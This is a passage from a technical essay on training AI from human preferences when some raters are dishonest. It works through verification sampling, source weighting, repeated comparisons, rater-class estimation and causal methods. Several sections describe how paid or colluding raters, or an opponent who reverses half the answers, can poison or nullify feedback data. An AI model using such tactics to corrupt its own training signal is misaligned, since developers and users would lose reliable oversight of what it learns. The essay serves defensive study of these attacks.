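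Zeng and Shen keep costs down by giving the same item to several workers and checking selected answers with a trusted expert. Suppose 20% of workers are good and wrong at most 1% of the time. Then at most 80.2% of the workers can give the same wrong answer, even if all the dishonest ones collude, because at most 1% of the good ones will join them. Any answer that more than 80.2% agree on must therefore be right. Otherwise, the developer can ask the expert and drop everyone who was wrong. This removes at least 19.8% of the workers but hardly any of the good ones, so a handful of checks is enough to leave an honest majority.

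The number of expert checks does not grow with the size of the dataset, and the result extends to comparisons between pairs of items. However, the good workers' error rate must be below α/16, which is 1.25% in this example. That may be realistic for facts, but honest people comparing the tone of two replies disagree much more often than that, so at least some of them would fail the test.

### Estimating the honest share from a pure sample

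It seems that a verified sample should also reveal how many of the other sources are honest. Statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation. Let V(S) be the fraction of verified answers of some kind S, and F(S) the fraction of all answers of that kind. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, explain that without further assumptions such samples determine only an upper limit:

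α ≤ the smallest value of F(S)/V(S), over all kinds of answer S.

In the running example, 60% of all answers favour A. Suppose a verified sample shows that honest raters favour A 90% of the time. Their answers for A can't exceed the total for A, so the honest share is at most 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The same calculation for B gives 0.4/0.1, which sets no further limit. The honest share is two thirds if the dishonest raters all chose B. It could be much lower if they mostly chose A, so the developer doesn't know how many raters are honest despite knowing exactly what honest raters want.

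The usual extra assumption is irreducibility, meaning that the dishonest distribution contains no hidden portion of the honest one. The honest share then equals the upper limit. Irreducibility holds if honest sources sometimes give a kind of answer that dishonest sources never give. It can also hold when both groups can give every possible answer. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different averages, where the pure sample's curve is at least as wide as the other. Almost all the data far enough out in one direction then come from the pure sample's group.

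Zhu and colleagues describe several situations in which irreducibility fails. A laboratory can measure the gamma rays from caesium-137, but some natural background radiation has the same energies and is indistinguishable from them. In public health, the pure sample may consist of people who reported a condition, while others who had it did not report it. A developer faces a similar problem if raters volunteer for vetting, because equally honest raters who did not volunteer remain in the rest of the data. Irreducibility also fails when dishonest raters behave well most of the time. In all these cases, standard methods overestimate the pure group's share.

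A weaker condition is enough. If the developer knows what fraction s of the answers of one kind are honest, then

α = s × F(S)/V(S).

Suppose an audit of the answers favouring A finds that 75% of them came from honest raters. The share of honest answers that favour A is then 0.75 × 0.6/0.9, or 50%. If the audit shows only that at most 75% came from honest raters, then 50% is an upper limit, which is still lower than the limit of two thirds without the audit.

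*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) points out that unlabelled data generally cannot show whether irreducibility holds, and proposes a condition that a developer can partly check. Suppose two vendors supply raters, with different shares of honest ones. Within both the honest and the dishonest group, liking long replies is unrelated to liking formal ones. The two tastes are still correlated in each vendor's combined data, because the groups differ in both. Subtracting the right multiple of one vendor's data from the other's leaves a single group, and the correlation disappears.

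Kanamori and colleagues prove that, if the groups differ in enough ways, only the original groups have this property. A developer can reject a bad candidate group by testing it on held-out data. The test can't show which of the recovered groups is honest, so the developer still needs some verified data.

### Weighting raters by spot checks

Verified answers can also be used to judge raters during training. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), in which an AI system learns from several evaluators at once. All the evaluators start with equal weight, and at each step the system receives a score from every one of them. Training then proceeds as follows:

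1. Occasionally, usually on 10% of steps, the system consults a trusted check, which gives its own score z. Ghasemi and Crowley call these checks axioms, and suggest safety rules or known facts.
2. For each evaluator, the system calculates the loss |y − z|, where y is the evaluator's score.
3. It multiplies the evaluator's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η controls how fast trust changes, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
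4. At every step, checked or not, it learns from the weighted average of the evaluators' scores.

The method converges under a condition called informational dominance. On average, even the worst honest evaluator must be closer to the checks than the best biased one, by some margin γ. After t checks, the biased evaluators' total weight is then at most

(number of biased evaluators / number of honest evaluators) × exp(−ηγt).

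With eight biased evaluators, two honest ones, η = 0.5 and γ = 1, ten checks reduce the biased evaluators' weight from 80% to less than 3%. The size of the biased majority hardly matters because it affects only the initial weights.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA with 80% of the evaluators biased. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava, which carried a 50-point penalty. The biased evaluators reported a penalty of only 1 point for lava and a reward of 10 for a worthless square of "candy". Agents that learned from the average or median score headed for the candy, while the ESA agent learned to distrust the biased evaluators and reached the goal. In a second test, biased evaluators penalised a simulated one-legged robot for moving. The robot trained with ESA hopped roughly as well as one trained on the true reward.

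A third test, with ten options, varied the share of biased evaluators. ESA did well up to 80%, whereas Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates reliability from agreement between raters, failed once the majority was biased. With no honest evaluators, every method failed. Ghasemi and Crowley report that ESA then distrusts every evaluator and chooses at random. But the algorithm as they describe it rescales the weights to sum to 1, so some evaluators must always keep their influence.

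The checks used in the tests also favored ESA. In the robot experiment, the paper describes the check as a simple test of whether effort produces movement, but its list of settings identifies the check's signal as the true reward. If the list is right, ESA received the true reward on about a tenth of its steps. The experiments do not compare ESA with a system that learns only from those steps, so they don't show how much the evaluators added.

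In the grid test, the lava check works because the evaluators who lie about candy also lie about lava. If they had reported lava correctly, the check would not have reduced their weight, and the false reward for candy would have remained. ESA gives each evaluator one weight for all topics, so it can miss an evaluator who is dishonest about only one topic, as can a corruption rate based on past performance.

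Ghasemi and Crowley also prove a result about evaluators who adjust their lies to avoid detection. If the checks are correct on average, with typical errors of size σ, then an evaluator whose bias exceeds 2σ loses influence. Smaller biases, which the paper treats as harmless, can still matter when replies are close in value. If σ is 1 and two replies differ by half a point, a bias of 1.5 points is below the threshold but large enough to reverse their order.

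The method depends mainly on the assumption that the checks are correct on average. Suppose the developer's checks score blunt medical advice 3 points too low. An honest nurse who gives such advice its true value has a loss of 3 at every check, while an evaluator who shares the developer's dislike of bluntness has no loss. With η = 0.5, ten checks reduce the nurse's weight relative to the other evaluator's by a factor of about three million. The method thus removes anyone who disagrees with a biased check exponentially fast, just as it removes dishonest evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley see the need to design checks by hand as their method's main limitation.

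### Verified sources who are honest but unrepresentative

Even honest verified sources can lead the developer to the wrong target. Meister and Valiant describe a company that wants to know what students think and has a large set of customer reviews, but can't tell which reviewers are students. The company hires a few students to rate some randomly chosen products, and the method uses their ratings to infer students' preferences for almost all the other products. If the company hired pensioners instead, the method would infer pensioners' preferences equally well.

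Using verified data to choose from a list of answers favors the group that the verified people belong to. That is the purpose in market research, but it is a risk for a developer who wants to know what all the honest raters think. Suppose 30% of raters sincerely prefer concise replies, 30% sincerely prefer detailed ones, and the other 40% are dishonest. The developer verifies 20 of its own engineers, who all like concise replies. Using their data, it chooses the concise group from the list and rejects the detailed group along with the dishonest raters. Verifying 2,000 such engineers would only make the developer more confident in the same mistake.

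Charikar and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires the verified points to come from the same distribution as all the honest data. Meeting that requirement means deciding which people the honest distribution includes, so choosing whom to verify partly determines who counts as honest.

Using an AI model as the verifier raises the same issue. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that predicts both the average score for each reply and how much opinions vary. Comparisons alone can't fix the scale, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The researchers therefore add labels for whether each reply exceeds a low and a high threshold of quality. If a reply has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its average must be 1 and its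 standard deviation about 1. These labels make the solution unique, but they come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the solution depends on those models' standards.

Choosing raters at random before vetting them is better, although some may refuse to take part. Suppose a developer selects 100 raters at random, of whom 60 pass the vetting, 10 fail and 30 refuse. Of the 60 who pass, 45 (75%) favour A. If the 30 who refused are all dishonest, 75% is the right figure for this sample. If they are all honest, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, depending on which reply they prefer. Persuading more of them to take part would narrow that range, but vetting extra volunteers would not.

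## What repeated answers from the same source reveal

Each rater in the 60% example answered once, anonymously. A developer who cannot vet more people may still be able to question the same people again, which requires only a record of which account gave each answer.

### What a single answer hides

Raters may split evenly over two replies for several reasons. Each rater may be torn and answer differently from day to day. The raters may belong to two camps with firm and opposite views. Or they may see no difference between the replies and pick one because the form requires an answer.

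Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous single answers cannot distinguish these cases. In their model, a rater who compares A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference on that occasion. The rater's lean is the chance that they prefer A minus the chance that they prefer B. Three numbers then describe the raters as a group:

- μ is the average lean.
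- V is the variance of the lean from rater to rater, which measures persistent disagreement.
- N is the average chance that a rater has no preference.

If raters without a preference in effect toss a fair coin, the share of answers for A is (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited single answers therefore determine μ, but V and N can take any non-negative values that satisfy

N ≤ 1 − |μ| and V ≤ 1 − N − μ².

A 60% share for A means that μ is 0.2, but different mixes of raters can produce that share. Every rater might pick A six times in ten, in which case V and N are both zero. Or 60% of raters might always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, which makes V equal to 0.96. Or 20% might always prefer A while the other 80% have no preference.

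A developer can average out the answers of raters who are torn, may want to serve two camps separately, and should probably ask a better question if most people have no preference. When two of these cases produce the same anonymous data, any test for telling them apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

It is generous to assume that raters without a preference choose as if by a fair coin. Suppose the form always shows A first, and these raters click on whatever comes first. Of the 60 answers out of 100 that favor A, 40 could then come from people with no preference and 20 from people who prefer A. The 40 answers for B all express a real preference, so people with a preference favor B by two to one. Shuffling the order of the replies removes this bias, but if a developer doesn't know how undecided raters choose, single answers do not determine even μ.

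### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Now suppose that some raters compare the same two replies twice. Saravanan and colleagues derive two disagreement rates:

- Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
- One rater gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − V)/2.

The gap between the two rates is V/2, where V is the persistent disagreement. In the 60% example, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters contradict their own earlier answers 20% of the time, the gap is 28 points and V is 0.56. If they contradict themselves 48% of the time, V is zero, which means there are no camps.

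Offering raters an option to abstain reveals N, but repeating the question does not, because a torn rater and a rater with no preference would both pick each answer about half the time. The table shows what a developer would see in each of the three cases that could produce a 50–50 split.

| Raters | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts themselves | Abstain when allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
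| Torn, with a preference that varies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The developer needs both abstention and repeats, because abstention alone cannot separate the first two rows and repeats alone cannot separate the first and third. Even with both, a single "no preference" button combines people who find the replies equally good with people who find them impossible to compare, and two buttons would separate them. Offering the abstain option twice also shows whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether those people lean towards one reply when they do choose.

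Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on 360 simulated comparisons, where the right response was to average the answers, to personalise or to ask again. A rule based on single answers was right a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Only the combination of repeated answers and abstentions reliably identified the right response in all three kinds of case. No people took part, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show how real raters behave when asked the same question twice.

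The theorem requires a rater's two answers to be independent once their stable type is fixed. A torn rater who remembers choosing A and chooses it again to seem consistent violates this requirement, and would be mistaken for a member of a camp. Leaving a week between the two questions would make raters less likely to remember their first answer, but would give them more time to change their minds. Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but about 400 repeated pairs are enough to estimate V with a standard error of 0.05, provided μ is already known from single answers.

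Repeated questions catch careless raters much better than corrupt ones. A contractor who clicks at random contradicts himself half the time, but a script or a contractor paid by a company to choose B never does. V measures stable differences between raters whatever their cause, so discarding inconsistent raters would remove some sincere people who are torn and keep everyone who is paid to be consistent.

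### Average benefit from one comparison each

Many developers want to find the reply that does people the most good on average, not just the one people choose more often. One comparison per person is not enough for that, even if everyone is honest.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each user a utility u between 0 and 1 for every reply. Users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same reliability β, so a user prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))). The paper then compares the best achievable average utility with the average utility a method achieves from single comparisons.

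Their proof uses a population in which each reply in any pair wins half the time. For example, with β = 5, suppose one special reply gives 20% of users a utility of 1, and every other reply gives them 0. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from each ordinary reply and 0 from the special one. The minority almost always choose the special reply, while the majority reject it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. The special reply therefore wins about half its comparisons, as does every ordinary reply, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

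Since all the comparisons are 50–50, the answers contain no clue to which reply is special, and with many replies to choose from a method can do little better than guess. In general, no method can guarantee an average utility within a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

of the best, or to be exact, no method can guarantee a smaller factor than this. For β = 5 it is about 2.5. The loss comes from the curve σ, which flattens out at the top. Someone who cares ten times as much about a reply cannot be ten times as likely to choose it.

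With several answers per user, a sufficiently elaborate method could look for the minority, whose choices are all consistent with one another. Standard RLHF gains nothing from the extra answers because it ignores who gave which answer, and Gölz and colleagues show that it remains subject to the same bound. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average, achieves the best possible factor. When the penalty for moving away from the starting system restricts RLHF's choices, RLHF can do exponentially worse as β grows.

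### What a little information about raters adds

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result about average utility to any continuous link between scores and choices. They then ask what a developer gains from knowing something about the raters.

The smallest addition is to link two answers to the same person. Let D be the average difference between users' scores for A and B, and S the variance of that difference across users. The share of answers for A is then approximately

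σ(D) + ½ σ″(D) × S,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Direct preference optimisation in effect leaves out the second term, as if everyone had the average preference. Anonymous answers cannot supply S with any standard type of estimator, but pairs of answers can, because lasting differences between people make each person's answers correlated. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of answers and use it to correct the training objective. The two answers can concern different requests, though the correction needs the model's prediction for the same request asked twice, so it may have to extrapolate.

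A much larger addition would be to collect an answer to every comparison from every type of user. Suppose there are three equally common types, whose scores for A exceed their scores for B by 3, −1 and −1. The average difference is one third of a point in A's favour, but A wins only 49.7% of comparisons. All three types choose A 6.9% of the time, and all three choose B 2.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies is the sum of the three differences, which is 1. Dividing by three gives the average difference.

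This method discards more than 90% of the comparisons in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct training objective of this kind can find the right answer only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste, but it requires building and storing more models.

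The researchers tested the agreement method using an eight-billion-parameter language model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The reward model matched the true average preference in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% under ordinary training. The test does not show the method's main drawback, because the researchers redrew the simulated answers to each comparison until all three types agreed, and real raters would not agree on request.

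Both additions also include every type of user in the average. If one type consists of people paid to lie, that average is the wrong target, even if a method recovers it very accurately.

### How many repeats are enough

Linking two answers to each person does not always show which reply is better on average. An example with two populations, again with β = 5, illustrates this. In the first, 20% of users choose A 98% of the time, and the other 80% choose it 38% of the time. In the second, A and B are swapped. If each user answers the same comparison up to three times, the developer sees the following.

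| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| One answer: A | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers: both A | 31% | 31% |
| Three answers: all A | 23% | 19% |
| Average utility of A minus that of B | +0.08 | −0.08 |

V is the same in both populations, and so is every frequency that can be measured from one or two answers per person. No method that links only two answers per person, including Shirali and colleagues' correction, can determine which reply is better here, but a third answer from each person distinguishes the two populations.

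Aiyer and Shao (2026) solve the general problem in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* If p is a user's chance of choosing A, then d answers from each user reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and nothing else about how p varies. The utility difference is ln(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial in p, so no finite number of these averages completely determines its average. For every d, they construct two populations with identical data and opposite rankings.

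The room for such pairs shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed is therefore proportional to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that this many repeats are necessary and sufficient when β is known and there are enough users.

The estimator matters too. An obvious method estimates each user's utility difference, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the results. But someone whose real preference is already at the cap can only be underestimated, and this bias raises the number of repeats to the order of 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao avoid it with a small change. If a user chooses A in W of d repeats, they estimate the difference as

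(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The average error of this estimate falls exponentially with d.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on β. By the error bound in their proof, 12 repeats are enough for a gap of 0.1 when β = 1, and 18 are enough for a gap of 0.01. When β = 5, a gap of 0.1 takes nearly 400, because users with strong preferences almost never choose the other reply, so it takes many repeats to learn how strong the preference is. Other estimators may need fewer.

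One of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws a random, usually small number of repeats for each user and gives more weight to the later answers of the few who continue. In one set of simulations, the method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user on average.

Existing datasets contain almost no repeats of the kind the theorem requires, in which the same user compares the same two models on the same task. Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous AI models, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and even those may not be repeats in this sense. The theorem also assumes that the repeats are independent. People who see the same two replies twelve times will remember their earlier answers, so a developer would have to use different examples of the same task and assume that the user's preference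 stays the same across them.

### Rating the raters

We can use repeated answers to sort individual sources as well as to describe the whole population. The classic method for sorting them is the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the correct assessment.

In the Dawid–Skene model, each item has an unobserved true category, and each rater has a table of error rates that gives the chance of each answer for each true category. Given the true category, the raters' answers are independent. To fit the model, a computer starts with a guess at each item's category, such as the majority answer, and uses these guesses to estimate the raters' error rates. It then recalculates the categories, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

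This can work without any correct answers because agreement between raters depends on how accurate they are. Take yes-or-no questions and raters who are equally accurate on both kinds. Give each rater a score c, equal to twice their accuracy minus one, so that a perfect rater has c = 1 and a random one has c = 0. For two independent raters,

2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = c₁ × c₂.

With two raters, the developer has one equation and two unknowns, but adding a third gives three equations and three unknowns. If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the products of their scores are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so the first rater's score is 0.8 and their accuracy is 90%. The other two raters' accuracies are 80% and 70%.

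But c₁ could also be −0.8. The raters would then be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every estimated answer would be reversed, which is Maya's minus sign again. People who use the model usually assume that raters are right more often than not, and they usually build in that assumption by starting from the majority answer.

### Two classes without names

The same reasoning can be used to sort raters instead of items. The hidden category is the rater's class, and three answers from one rater replace answers from three raters. The answers must be independent given the rater's class. The joint frequencies of three answers per rater usually fit only one set of classes, whereas those of two answers fit many.

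Suppose each rater compares three pairs of replies about headaches. In every pair, reply A recommends a particular brand of tablet and reply B recommends no brand. The developer finds that

- 60% of raters choose A in any one comparison,
- 49.5% choose A in any two, and
- 43.9% choose A in all three (43.875% before rounding).

If there are two classes, which choose A with probabilities x and y, these frequencies determine both. Writing s for x + y and q for xy,

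0.495 = 0.6s − q and 0.43875 = 0.495s − 0.6q.

The solution is s = 1.05 and q = 0.135, which makes x and y equal to 0.9 and 0.15. For the overall share to be 60%, the split between the classes must be 60% to 40%. With only two answers per rater, the developer could not have ruled out two equally sized classes that choose A 97% and 23% of the time.

The developer now knows the size and the habits of each class exactly. At least four accounts of who is honest still fit:

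- A rival company pays the smaller class. Honest answers favour A 90% of the time.
- The tablet's maker pays the larger class. Honest answers favour A 15% of the time.
- Nobody is paid, and the classes have different tastes. Honest answers favour A 60% of the time.
- The maker pays 40 out of every 60 people in the larger class to answer like the tablet's real enthusiasts. The 60 honest raters that remain out of every 100 favour A 40% of the time.

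All four accounts predict the same frequency for every pattern of answers, so a fourth or fifth question of the same kind would not distinguish them. The assumption that most raters are honest rules out only the second account. Most raters are also honest in the fourth, where the honest raters mostly prefer B.

Statisticians know a version of this as label switching. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) explains that renaming the classes of a mixture does not change the distribution of the data, and therefore defines identifiability so that the order of the classes does not count. This is reasonable for someone who wants to describe voters or customers, but a developer looking for honest raters needs to know which class is honest, and the definition leaves that out.

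To supply the label, the developer has to assume first that honesty follows the boundaries between the classes, which rules out the fourth account. It then needs some further fact or assumption to say which class is the honest one:

- Honest raters form the largest class. In the example, that selects the class that likes A.
- Honest raters are right more often than not about something the developer can check. This suits facts better than tastes.
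- Dishonesty has a recognisable cause. If one class appears only after a company starts offering money, for instance, the developer has grounds to suspect it.

If all the honest raters belong to the same class, a little verified data can also show which class that is, just as it can show which answer to choose from a list.

### Classes of people who rank things

Stronger assumptions about how people choose can make up for missing links between their answers. If there are two classes and each follows its own Bradley–Terry formula, then

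P(A preferred to B) = w σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + (1 − w) σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)),

where w is the share of the first class and r₁ and r₂ are the two sets of scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". For a long time, nobody knew whether single comparisons between pairs could determine their parameters.

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that they generally can if there are at least five items. That threshold is plausible because five items have ten pairs, which give ten observable percentages for the model's nine unknowns (four score differences for each class and the share w). Four items would give only six percentages for seven unknowns.

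This does not contradict Saravanan and colleagues, who consider one comparison at a time and assume nothing about the scores. Zhang and colleagues combine information from all ten pairs, and assume that there are only two classes and that both follow the formula exactly. If there is a third class, or if people depart from the formula, the calculation may still return two classes, which may not correspond to any actual group of people.

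The word "generally" also hides something. The result is what mathematicians call generic identifiability, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. A set of parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of being an exception. The exceptions nevertheless exist, and someone can choose them. Suppose half the raters are honest with scores r, and the other half reverse every answer. Each comparison then comes out at

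½ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + ½ σ(r(B) − r(A)) = ½,

whatever r is. An opponent who controls half the accounts and knows what honest raters like can arrange this deliberately, and the single comparisons then contain no information about what anyone wants. Gölz and colleagues' population, in which every pair also comes out even, is another exception. And since small errors in the percentages matter more and more near an exception, an opponent who only comes close can still make the required amount of data impractical.

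If the developer knew which answers came from the same rater, it would detect the reversal. Once each rater had answered several questions, the developer would see two groups with opposite scores, although nothing would show which group was honest.

Rankings are one way to collect linked answers, because a person who ranks five replies gives ten comparisons at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It supposes that a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(score), then picks a second from what is left in the same way, and so on. For mixtures of k such classes, Zhao and colleagues prove three things:

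- With 2k − 1 items or fewer, some mixtures have an exact double with different classes.
- Two classes can always be recovered from rankings of four items.
- With m items, where m is at least six, generic identifiability holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! classes. That is two classes for six items, six for eight and 24 for ten.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs according to how they ranked five candidates. The first result applies to four blocs when there are fewer than eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well, though the paper does not show that one does.

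Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion for language models. In their setting, two-way comparisons do not identify hidden differences between users, but richer feedback such as rankings can. Their "ternary" feedback is a ranking of three replies, which shows how one person's preferences relate to each other. This is different from adding an abstain option to a two-way comparison, because abstaining shows that the person has no preference.

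### Sources that copy each other

All these methods for sorting raters or items require independence within a class. Colluding sources violate this requirement, which can do more damage than adding noise.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 share their answers, which are right 60% of the time, while rater 3 works alone and is right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58% of questions. In the notation used for Dawid and Skene's model, the products for the three pairs are 1, 0.16 and 0.16. The formula then gives raters 1 and 2 a score of 1, or 100% accuracy, and rater 3 a score of 0.16, or 58% accuracy. A developer who trusted these estimates would accept the answer from raters 1 and 2 on every question, even when rater 3 disagreed.

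Two contractors who paste their questions into the same chatbot will make the same mistakes even if they never conspire. A bad mood that lasts all afternoon can similarly link one person's answers, which the model treats as separate evidence about that person's class. A group of paid raters could also follow several scripts and show up as several small classes.

More raters make it possible to test for copying. Four independent raters have six pairs but only four unknown accuracies, so the agreement rates have to fit together. If C₁₂ stands for the product c₁c₂ and so on, then

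C₁₂ × C₃₄ = C₁₃ × C₂₄ = C₁₄ × C₂₃.

Now suppose there is a fourth rater who works alone and is also right 90% of the time. The first product is now 0.64 and the other two are about 0.03, so somebody must be copying. One explanation is that raters 1 and 2 share their answers, while raters 3 and 4 agree because they are accurate. Another is that raters 1 and 2 are both perfect, while raters 3 and 4 are mediocre and collude. Both predict the same frequency for every combination of answers, so the test can detect collusion but can't show which pair is responsible.

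## Causal effects for people nobody can identify

Repeated answers can divide raters into classes without showing which class is honest. Similarly, researchers who run medical and economic trials often want to know how a treatment affects a group whose members they can't identify. They can still measure the effect for one such group, the compliers, who take the treatment if assigned to it and don't otherwise.

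### Four responses to an assignment

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, illustrates the method with a trial of flu vaccination. The researchers could not force anyone to have the vaccine, so they sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Some patients went without the vaccine even though their doctor got a letter, and others had it even though their doctor got none. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients would be misleading, because people at high risk from flu are probably keener to have the vaccine.

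What a patient does may depend on whether their doctor got a letter, but nobody ever sees what the same patient would do in both cases. If "assigned" means that the doctor got a letter, there are four types of patient.

| Type | Takes the treatment if assigned | Takes it if not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes |
| Complier | Yes | No |
| Never-taker | No | No |
| Defier | No | Yes |

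Three assumptions make it possible to calculate the average effect on compliers:

- Assignment is random, so each type makes up the same share of the assigned and unassigned groups.
- Assignment affects people's outcomes only by changing whether they take the treatment. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.
- There are no defiers.

Suppose 60% of the assigned group and 20% of the unassigned group take a treatment, and their average outcomes are 0.50 and 0.42. Without defiers, the 20% who take the treatment unassigned must be always-takers, and the 40% who go without it despite being assigned must be never-takers. That leaves 40% as compliers. Write a and n for the average outcomes of always-takers and never-takers, which assignment does not change, and c₁ and c₀ for the compliers' average outcomes with and without the treatment. Then

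0.50 = 0.2a + 0.4n + 0.4c₁ and 0.42 = 0.2a + 0.4n + 0.4c₀.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a and n. The result is 0.08 = 0.4(c₁ − c₀), so the treatment raises the compliers' average outcome by 0.20. In general,

effect on compliers = difference in average outcomes / difference in take-up.

Economists call this the local average treatment effect. The researchers know the size of the group and the effect on it, but they cannot identify any of its members. An assigned person who takes the treatment is a complier with probability two thirds and otherwise an always-taker. An unassigned person who goes without it is equally likely to be a complier or a never-taker. The exception is a trial in which unassigned people cannot get the treatment. Such a trial has no always-takers, so everyone who takes the treatment is a complier.

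In the flu trial, 30.8% of patients whose doctor got a letter had the vaccine, compared with 18.9% of the other patients, so compliers made up 11.9% of patients. Flu-related hospital visits were 1.5 percentage points less common in the letter group. Dividing this difference by 11.9% gives an estimated reduction of 12.5 points among compliers. The standard error is 9 points, because dividing by a small difference in take-up also magnifies the sampling error. The effect is identified, but 2,861 patients were too few to estimate it well.

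### When the assumptions fail

Randomising the letters guarantees only the first assumption. A letter might also prompt a doctor to warn high-risk patients to avoid infection, which would affect always-takers even though they would have had the vaccine anyway. Imbens gives another example from research using the US draft lottery to measure how military service affects later earnings. Some men with unlucky numbers may have stayed in education or left the country to avoid serving, and either choice could have changed their earnings.

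The statistician David Freedman asked why there should be no defiers. Imbens replies that assignment usually works as an incentive, and few people respond to an incentive by doing the opposite. This reply is less convincing when chance decides which of two officials assesses each applicant. Even if one official is stricter on average, the more lenient one may reject some applicants whom the stricter one would accept.

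A few defiers bias the estimate only slightly if compliers greatly outnumber them and the treatment affects both groups similarly. But suppose the 60% and 20% take-up came from 50% compliers, 10% defiers and 10% always-takers, and that the treatment raises outcomes by 0.1 for compliers and 0.5 for defiers. Assignment then adds 0.05 to the average outcome through the compliers and subtracts 0.05 through the defiers, so the formula gives an effect of zero even though the treatment benefits both groups.

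### What else the data reveal about compliers

The same kind of subtraction gives the compliers' average characteristics. Suppose the people who take the treatment have an average age of 40 in the assigned group and 50 in the unassigned group. Those in the unassigned group are all always-takers. Those in the assigned group are a mixture of always-takers, who are 20% of everyone, and compliers, who are 40%. If x is the compliers' average age, then

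0.6 × 40 = 0.2 × 50 + 0.4x,

so x is 35. Researchers can do this for any characteristic they recorded before the trial, so they can describe compliers as a group in some detail.

Replacing age with the outcome gives c₁, and a similar calculation for people who did not take the treatment gives c₀. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses these formulas to test the assumptions, because an impossible value for either average is evidence against them. In the flu trial, the estimated share of compliers who would visit hospital if vaccinated is about −0.5%. This is close enough to zero that it could be sampling error, and Imbens notes that the violation is not statistically significant. Averages between 0% and 100% would not have proved the assumptions right, since many violations also produce averages in that range.

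### People who would survive either way

Compliers are an example of a principal stratum, a group defined by how something that happens after assignment would turn out under each treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced the term in 2002. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* applies the idea to US counties, grouping them by how their air pollution would respond to a regulation.

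Principal strata are especially common in studies where some patients die. If a trial measures quality of life after a year, patients who have died have no score. Comparing the survivors in each group is unfair, because a good treatment may keep alive frail patients who then lower its average score. Researchers therefore often study the always-survivors, who would live under either treatment. An international guideline for drug trials includes principal strata among its strategies for handling events that occur after randomisation (Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2020, *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework*).

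We can't rely on the exclusion restriction here, because the treatment may well affect always-survivors directly. Without it, the data usually give only a range for that effect. The textbook's example is a trial that put patients with lung injuries on ventilators delivering either smaller or traditional volumes of air. Survival was 74.7% with smaller volumes and 64.6% with traditional ones. If everyone who would survive with traditional volumes would also survive with smaller ones, then 64.6% of patients were always-survivors and another 10.1% would survive only with smaller volumes.

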